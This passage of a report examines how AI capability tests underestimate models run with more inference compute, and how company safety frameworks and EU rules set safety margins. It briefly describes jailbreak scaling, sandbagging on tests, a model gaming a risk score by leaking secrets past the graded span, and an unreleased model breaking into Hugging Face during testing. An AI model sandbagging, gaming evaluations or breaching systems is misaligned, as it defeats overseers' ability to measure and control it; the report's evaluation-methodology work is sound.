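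Testers should therefore estimate the spread of difficulty instead of drawing a line through the average scores. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests on simulated data, this reduced the error in b about tenfold. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* explains what is wrong with the line. The scores at different values of k come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and a pattern at small k may give way to another at large k. Its researchers fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each task, and then calculate

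pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution

They also use more of their samples on the hardest tasks, since for large k it hardly matters whether an easy task has a p of 25% or 75%. With 10,000 samples in total, their forecasts followed the true curve much more closely than earlier methods did. They had measured the true curve with 10,000 samples for every problem.

o1's results on Cybench show what such a forecast looks like. o1 succeeded in 34.5% of attempts and solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten. A beta distribution that matches both figures predicts 53% after 100 attempts and 60% after 1,000. This is a warning that ten attempts may not be enough, but not a precise forecast. The same distribution implies that o1 would solve about ten challenges every time, when in fact it solved 13. Nearly all the predicted gains come from the 22 challenges that o1 never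 solved, about which the test provides the least information.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) applies a similar fit to jailbreaks. It shows that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows, because some attacks gain more from repetition. A developer that tests each attack once may therefore focus on defending against one that is less effective than others when repeated.

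### Long runs with no successes

All these methods need some successes, or a measurable probability or level of severity. A single long run may provide none of these. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thousand runs of 10 million tokens would all have failed, and a pass@k forecast from them would have given little indication that a longer run could succeed.

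Extending the curve of partial progress is risky too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scored their solutions with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Spending the budget on separate attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase, because each of eleven comparable attempts is equally likely to be the best, which gives a group of ten odds of 10 to 1 against the other one. The agents kept improving up to the largest budget, but in long runs their gains from each tenfold increase eventually shrank. Extending a straight line from the steepest part of the curve would therefore overestimate the result. Beyond what the researchers call the scaling inflection point, starting several separate sessions works at least as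 well as continuing one. Testers could switch to pass@k forecasts at that point, but finding it takes fairly long runs.

In July 2026, AISI was developing methods to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, which it listed as an open question. It was also trying to establish "minimum informative budgets". It judges whether a budget is large enough by checking whether more compute still lets the model solve new tasks. It has not yet published a minimum informative budget for particular tasks.

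McFadyen and colleagues break down the curves into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of tokens the model needs for the tasks within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Low reliability is a fairly small problem for a tester, because a few more runs at the same budget will reveal the successes. Low reach is harder to interpret, since the missing tasks may need a longer run, a better scaffold or a better model. A minimum budget based on reach therefore addresses a gap in the results that repeating short runs cannot fill.

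Deciding that a curve has stopped rising is also difficult. McFadyen and colleagues' rule for this, a cut-off of 1 percentage point, applies to the growth at the token limit:

g = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀(2)

On AISI's 71 hacking tasks, with five runs of each, one extra success adds about 0.28 points to the score. A model with one new success in the second half of its budget would have a g of 0.94 and count as having levelled off, while one with two would have a g of 1.87 and count as still improving. Even if a model had no new successes in that half, it might still solve another task if given three times the budget limit.

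Another approach is to test the later parts of a long task directly. Testers can prepare the state an agent would be in after each milestone, start it there, and see whether it can reach the next one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, worked out what can be concluded if every such attempt fails. The answer depends on what a failed attempt costs the agent. Let a task have k milestones, each with a small chance p of success, and let the agent make B attempts in total, counting one for each milestone it tries. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is approximately

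B · p^k

If it keeps all its progress, the chance is approximately

(B · p)^k / k!

Consider a task with four milestones, where an agent has a 1% chance of passing each one per attempt. Over 50 attempts, the agent has about one chance in two million of finishing if it starts over each time, and about one in 600 if it keeps its progress.

In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The tester wants to be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The 40 failures support this conclusion for up to 185 attempts if failures send the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. This is a problem for cyber tests in particular, because an intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails.

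The calculation gives an upper bound where an ordinary forecast would have nothing to fit. But it depends on the "transport assumption" that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared states. The test does not check this assumption. An agent that has worked its way into a network may have learned things on the way that the testers left out of the prepared state, or it may find a route that skips a milestone.

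### When the model, the scaffold or the attacker changes

A forecast from low-budget runs applies only to the system that produced them. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines a task's success probability for a fixed agent and grading method, and notes that the distribution of these probabilities can change with either the agent or the mix of tasks. For example, more runs of GPT-6 Astra with the standard scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 would have measured its score more precisely but would not have shown that another scaffold could raise it to almost 100%. Testers therefore have to refit the distribution after any large change to the scaffold, which they cannot do for scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

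New models cause the same problem. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models had greater reach on all six benchmarks they analysed. On three of the benchmarks, including the hacking tasks, the gains were significantly larger on harder tasks, where an older model is likely to have failed every attempt. METR does project time horizons for future models, but only by assuming that a trend across past models will continue.

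Adaptive attackers are the hardest case, because most of the formulas treat each attempt as independent, while an attacker who learns from failures becomes more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 10% of the time. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure, that figure is about 43%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* explicitly excludes agents that repair their code after seeing an error and attackers who adapt their prompts. Jones and colleagues likewise studied only attackers who do not adapt.

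Angell and colleagues found that having another model paraphrase a harmful request can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer, even when the paraphrase isn't meant to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about one in a million to 19%. The researchers could still estimate the risk of unseen paraphrases from a sample of others, but they tested this on a set only about twice as large as the sample.

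The test set may also lack an entire kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined the extreme-value forecast on real prompts that a public collection had marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They show that such errors can occur when the test set happens to contain no prompts of a rare, high-risk kind. The ten highest scores then come only from ordinary prompts, so fitting the line more carefully would not correct the error.

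Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its worst results follow the forecast line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 and made the worst failures less severe. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Training against a risk score can also teach a model to score well without becoming safer, for example by giving away a secret after the part of its answer that the test covers. They checked for this particular problem and did not find it.

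Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release. A developer can measure how close real queries come to producing a failure and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. These measurements also let the developer notice when attackers change their methods. The developer can do this only while it runs the model itself.

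## Safety margins in company frameworks and European rules, October 2024 to 2026

Forecasts from runs that use little compute are sometimes wrong by a factor of thousands, so a developer that relies on them must decide how much caution to add. AI companies describe how they decide this in their safety frameworks, where a safety margin usually takes one of three forms. An early alarm is a test that a model is expected to pass well before it becomes dangerous. A retest rule requires new tests after a set time or a set amount of progress. A precautionary rule requires stronger safeguards whenever the developer cannot rule out danger, even if no test has shown it.

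Early alarms and retest rules depend on each other. Let m be the dangerous level divided by the level that sets off the alarm, g the factor by which capability may grow before the next test, and u the factor by which tests understate capability. A model that just avoids the alarm will stay below the dangerous level until the next test only if

m ≥ g × u

Anthropic's 2023 policy set its alarm a factor of 6 in effective compute below the dangerous level and required testing after every fourfold increase. That left room for tests to understate a model's effective compute by a factor of 1.5. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much inference compute as the testers did helps about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. To cover that gap with the same testing interval, the alarm would have to be set a factor of about 20 below the dangerous level.

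A precautionary rule can be applied without estimating u. But someone has to judge whether the tests have ruled out danger, and that person usually works for the company that wants to release the model.

### Anthropic drops its fixed buffer

Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy on October 15, 2024, about a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. The new policy contained all three kinds of margin. One danger it covered was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. As an early warning of this, Anthropic would check whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It would run a full set of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold,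 it would "act as though" the model had passed it.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It had also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

In a public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortcomings in its first year of testing. In one area, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers, which are two of the simplest ways to use more inference compute. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

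The new elicitation standard set no dollar figure. It required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". Anthropic told them to assume that attackers might steal the model or get past its safeguards, and to test versions without safety training. Its examples of an attacker's resources were scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It did not list inference compute, although a realistic attacker can buy tokens. The word "extrapolate" also allows testers to use a smaller budget than an attacker would and estimate what the larger budget would achieve, which is hard to do reliably.

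The policy took some later improvement into account. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant that a moderately resourced group could use the technique without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. Anthropic also asked for informal forecasts of how much its test results would improve before the next round. A cautious forecaster and an optimistic one could both follow the policy and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

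An early alarm also stops being useful once models set it off. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was near the middle of Anthropic's range of two to eight hours, and that Opus 4.6's was well above that range. Once a model can do such tasks, a developer has to test for the dangerous capability itself, which is harder. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

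### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The July 2026 version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that a developer whose models reach a threshold make a "strong argument" that those models will not lead to catastrophe. The burden of proof is still on the developer, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unless other companies do too.

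The policy mentions elicitation only in its record of past changes. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The people who run the tests and write the reports decide how much inference compute to allow and how far to discount a low score.

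One threshold does limit the cost of inference. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". A model that cost 20 times as much as the staff would not meet this condition. If the price of a given capability fell 13-fold a year, the average that Roodman and Bye found on benchmarks, the model would come within the limit in about six and a half months. If the price only halved each year, it would take two years. The threshold can also be met regardless of cost if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

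Outside reviewers could check some of these judgements. Anthropic says it will choose reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, and give them reports with almost nothing redacted. But the policy guarantees a full outside review only when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits significant information. If a model scored too low because of a small token budget, it might never be classed as past that threshold, and its report would not be guaranteed a full review.

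### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is more specific about elicitation. OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything its assumed attacker could get out of the model. To do this, it uses the "highest-capability tier of system settings", a version of the model that rarely refuses and the "best presently-available scaffolds". It also treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's capabilities.

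This partly answers thezvi's complaint about the o1 tests, since OpenAI committed to accounting for the uncertainty in a lower bound, but it did not say how. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have become dangerous. OpenAI does not specify how far below the dangerous level these scores should be, and the final decision depends on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If a model stays below the thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action.

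OpenAI's framework describes a numerical correction for one problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Testers can either find a way around the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. The framework has no similar provision for a tight token budget, though testers could handle one in the same way, by rating the model on an estimate of its score with ten times the tokens.

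OpenAI's framework also has no fixed timetable for retests. The company tests new models and significant changes to existing ones, such as letting users fine-tune them. It promises to follow new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests "as needed". The framework does not automatically require a new test if users start running an unchanged model for longer.

OpenAI's framework also noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training, which let the company release better models more often. OpenAI therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, supported by occasional deeper studies. But testing what reasoning models can do may take longer and cost more. A few months later, OpenAI relied on results from GPT-5's ordinary setting to assess the pro setting, which seems inconsistent with its intention to test at the highest settings.

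*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one. It objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to the margin for under-elicitation, because OpenAI could treat a lower bound on a model's capabilities as almost exact and still follow the text.

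In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit European and Californian rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. OpenAI says in it that risk assessments may take place during development and after deployment, which allows for retests but does not schedule any. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but in September it was still rating its Astra model against the existing framework's Critical threshold.

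### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind relies mainly on "early warning evaluations". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, each of these has an alert threshold that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. The company aims to provide suitable scaffolds and other tools during testing, so that the test reflects the systems people are likely to build with the model.

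In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions call for regular tests but omit those figures. Like Anthropic, the company kept the idea of a buffer but stopped committing to its size, so outsiders cannot tell whether the buffer would cover a user who applies ten or a hundred times as much inference compute as the test did.

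### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic first used its precautionary rule for a new model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It could not clearly rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, although it had not established that the model could. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could release such a model once the stronger safeguards were in place and it had checked that the model did not need even stronger ones.

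Anthropic cited the model's improved knowledge and abilities in this area and the difficulty of assessing a model close to a threshold. It did not list possible under-elicitation as a separate reason. The decision was also less strict because, eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats did not warrant this protection, partly because few employees could steal the model.

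OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, which it described as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI already regarded test results in general as lower bounds, but it did not cite a small test budget or poor elicitation as the reason for this rating.

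Such a rule can take effect quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of results, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack.

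The precaution proved justified within a month. However, OpenAI acted because Astra's results were strong, and the 2025 decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI also concerned models close to a threshold. None of the three decisions shows what a company would do about a model that scored low with a small inference budget but might score much higher with a large one, which is the situation inference scaling creates.

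OpenAI did underestimate a different model that summer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The low estimate therefore affected safety before any release, because OpenAI decided on the basis of it that a safeguard was unnecessary.

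In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. It announced the rewrite less than two weeks after finding that it could not rule out that level for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, describes Astra and the Hugging Face incident as two separate signs of growing risk.

### The European code

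The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with inference compute more directly than these company frameworks. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to minimise under-elicitation with state-of-the-art techniques, which include fine-tuning the model and adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools. Their elicitation should at least match what relevant attackers could do, and their tests should match how people are expected to use the model.

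Under the code, testing teams should also have enough compute to run tests for sufficiently long, run them in parallel and repeat them. But the code doesn't specify a number of tokens, so a developer could reasonably defend a budget of 5 million per attempt for software tasks by citing the plateau METR found. The same budget would be hard to defend for cyberattacks, given AISI's results.

The code requires developers to use a safety margin that suits the risk when they decide whether that risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation and safeguards that fail. Developers therefore have to consider both g and u in the formula above, but they choose the values themselves.

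Developers also agree to run lighter tests at set trigger points between full assessments. They can define these points by time, training compute or other measures, and the code lists inference compute as an example. They must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models would roughly triple between updates. The doubling time describes progress across successive models rather than changes in one model after release, so it probably overstates how outdated a report becomes for the model it covers.

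Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes signing as one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that does not sign must do so in another way. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under its original timetable the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. Because the code sets no number for test budgets or safety margins, the Commission would have to argue in a dispute that a developer's budget was inadequate or its margin unsuitable.

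California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their own frameworks, and they risk fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. As an awkward side effect, a company that promises a sixfold buffer is easier to fine than one that promises to use good judgement.

### How specific the frameworks are

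Stelling and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the scores are low partly because companies have not adopted practices their competitors already use.

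That explanation is weaker for safety margins. Margins fall mainly under risk analysis and evaluation, where even a company that copied every best practice would have scored only 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. This is consistent with Anthropic's reason for abandoning its sixfold buffer.

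Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also point out that better scaffolds may require stronger safeguards even if the model has not changed. Yet every company in their review scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Without defining acceptable risk, a company can't easily show that its margin is large enough.

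Anthropic's lead is clearest in naming an executive risk officer to make such decisions. It scored 75% for documenting this role, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% and the other eight companies scored zero. The officer could insist on a larger test budget or accept a small one. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague framework may still test its models well.

### Budgets in system cards

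Readers can judge a safety margin better if they know how hard the testers tried. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found large differences in what companies disclosed. Meta described its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in a single sentence. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation at all. OpenAI's system card for o1 was the most detailed of those they examined.

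Bowen and colleagues were mainly concerned with safeguards and wanted companies to publish results with and without them, but their proposal would also help with inference compute. They suggested that companies share their methods with government testers if security prevents full publication. A token limit is much less sensitive than the tasks, so there is little reason to keep it from the public.

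OpenAI has since disclosed somewhat more about how its models use tokens. Before releasing Astra, it tested whether the model could exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer output tokens, so a larger token budget doesn't explain the improvement. Astra might succeed even more often if a user gave it as many tokens as Sol had used.

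To judge whether a low score is reassuring, readers need the token limit for each attempt, the number of attempts, and results for at least two budgets. Outside testers have come closest to providing this. METR gave a figure of 32 million tokens, and AISI published curves that extend to 100 million. In its 2024 system card for o1-preview, OpenAI gave the number of attempts and rounds allowed in its hacking tests, but readers cannot tell from those figures whether more compute would have raised the score.

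The European code should give regulators more of this information, since developers that sign it send their reports to the EU's AI Office. The public may not see the same details. Anthropic now discloses every redaction in its published Risk Reports and tries to explain each one briefly.

### The case against wide margins

Wide safety margins usually burden legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defense, and might interrupt long-running agent tasks. The precautions may therefore be most disruptive for the customers who benefit most from extra inference compute. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers.

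A margin can also be wide because a threshold was set too low. In 2023 Anthropic decided that a model with certain abilities to replicate itself would need ASL-3 safeguards. A year later it concluded that those abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not justify such safeguards. If a model had met the threshold in the meantime, Anthropic would have imposed restrictions that it later considered unjustified.

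Inference scaling makes this problem worse because the possible budget has no obvious limit. Any model might do better with a thousand times more tokens or a scaffold that nobody has written yet. A company that took every such possibility seriously could never release anything. Competition adds to the difficulty. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

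The main reply is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the chance that someone will use an unprotected model to cause severe harm, s the share of the expected harm that safeguards would prevent, L the loss and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if

p × s × L > C

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent half of a $200 billion loss, they would be worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss without them is above 0.1%. That probability is exactly 0.1% if there is a 10% chance that the tests missed a dangerous capability and a 1% chance that somebody would then use it to cause this much harm.

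The reply is strong but not decisive, because critics can accept the formula and still argue that p is far smaller, especially for a model that failed every relevant test by a wide margin. Supporters can answer that those failures are weak evidence if the testers used a small budget. Both sides would need evidence from longer runs to settle the disagreement.

The drawbacks of precaution also depend on the safeguard. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic aimed its new filters at a narrow set of questions about weapons, so most users should have noticed little. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. A company can relax these measures if further tests are reassuring, whereas publishing a model's weights is irreversible.

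Competition is a better reason to adopt common rules than to accept narrow margins. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The size of OpenAI's margin still depends partly on the safeguards of the least careful company. The European code reduces this pressure because every developer that signs it makes the same commitments, though each still chooses its own margin.

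Developers can also reduce the need for a wide margin by testing with larger budgets. At AISI's average price per run, its comparison of ten models on hacking tasks would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, far less than delaying a major model by a few weeks. A developer that considers its evidence on cyberattacks weak can therefore usually afford to gather better evidence. Biological risk is harder to test this way, because using more tokens cannot show whether a novice could carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory.
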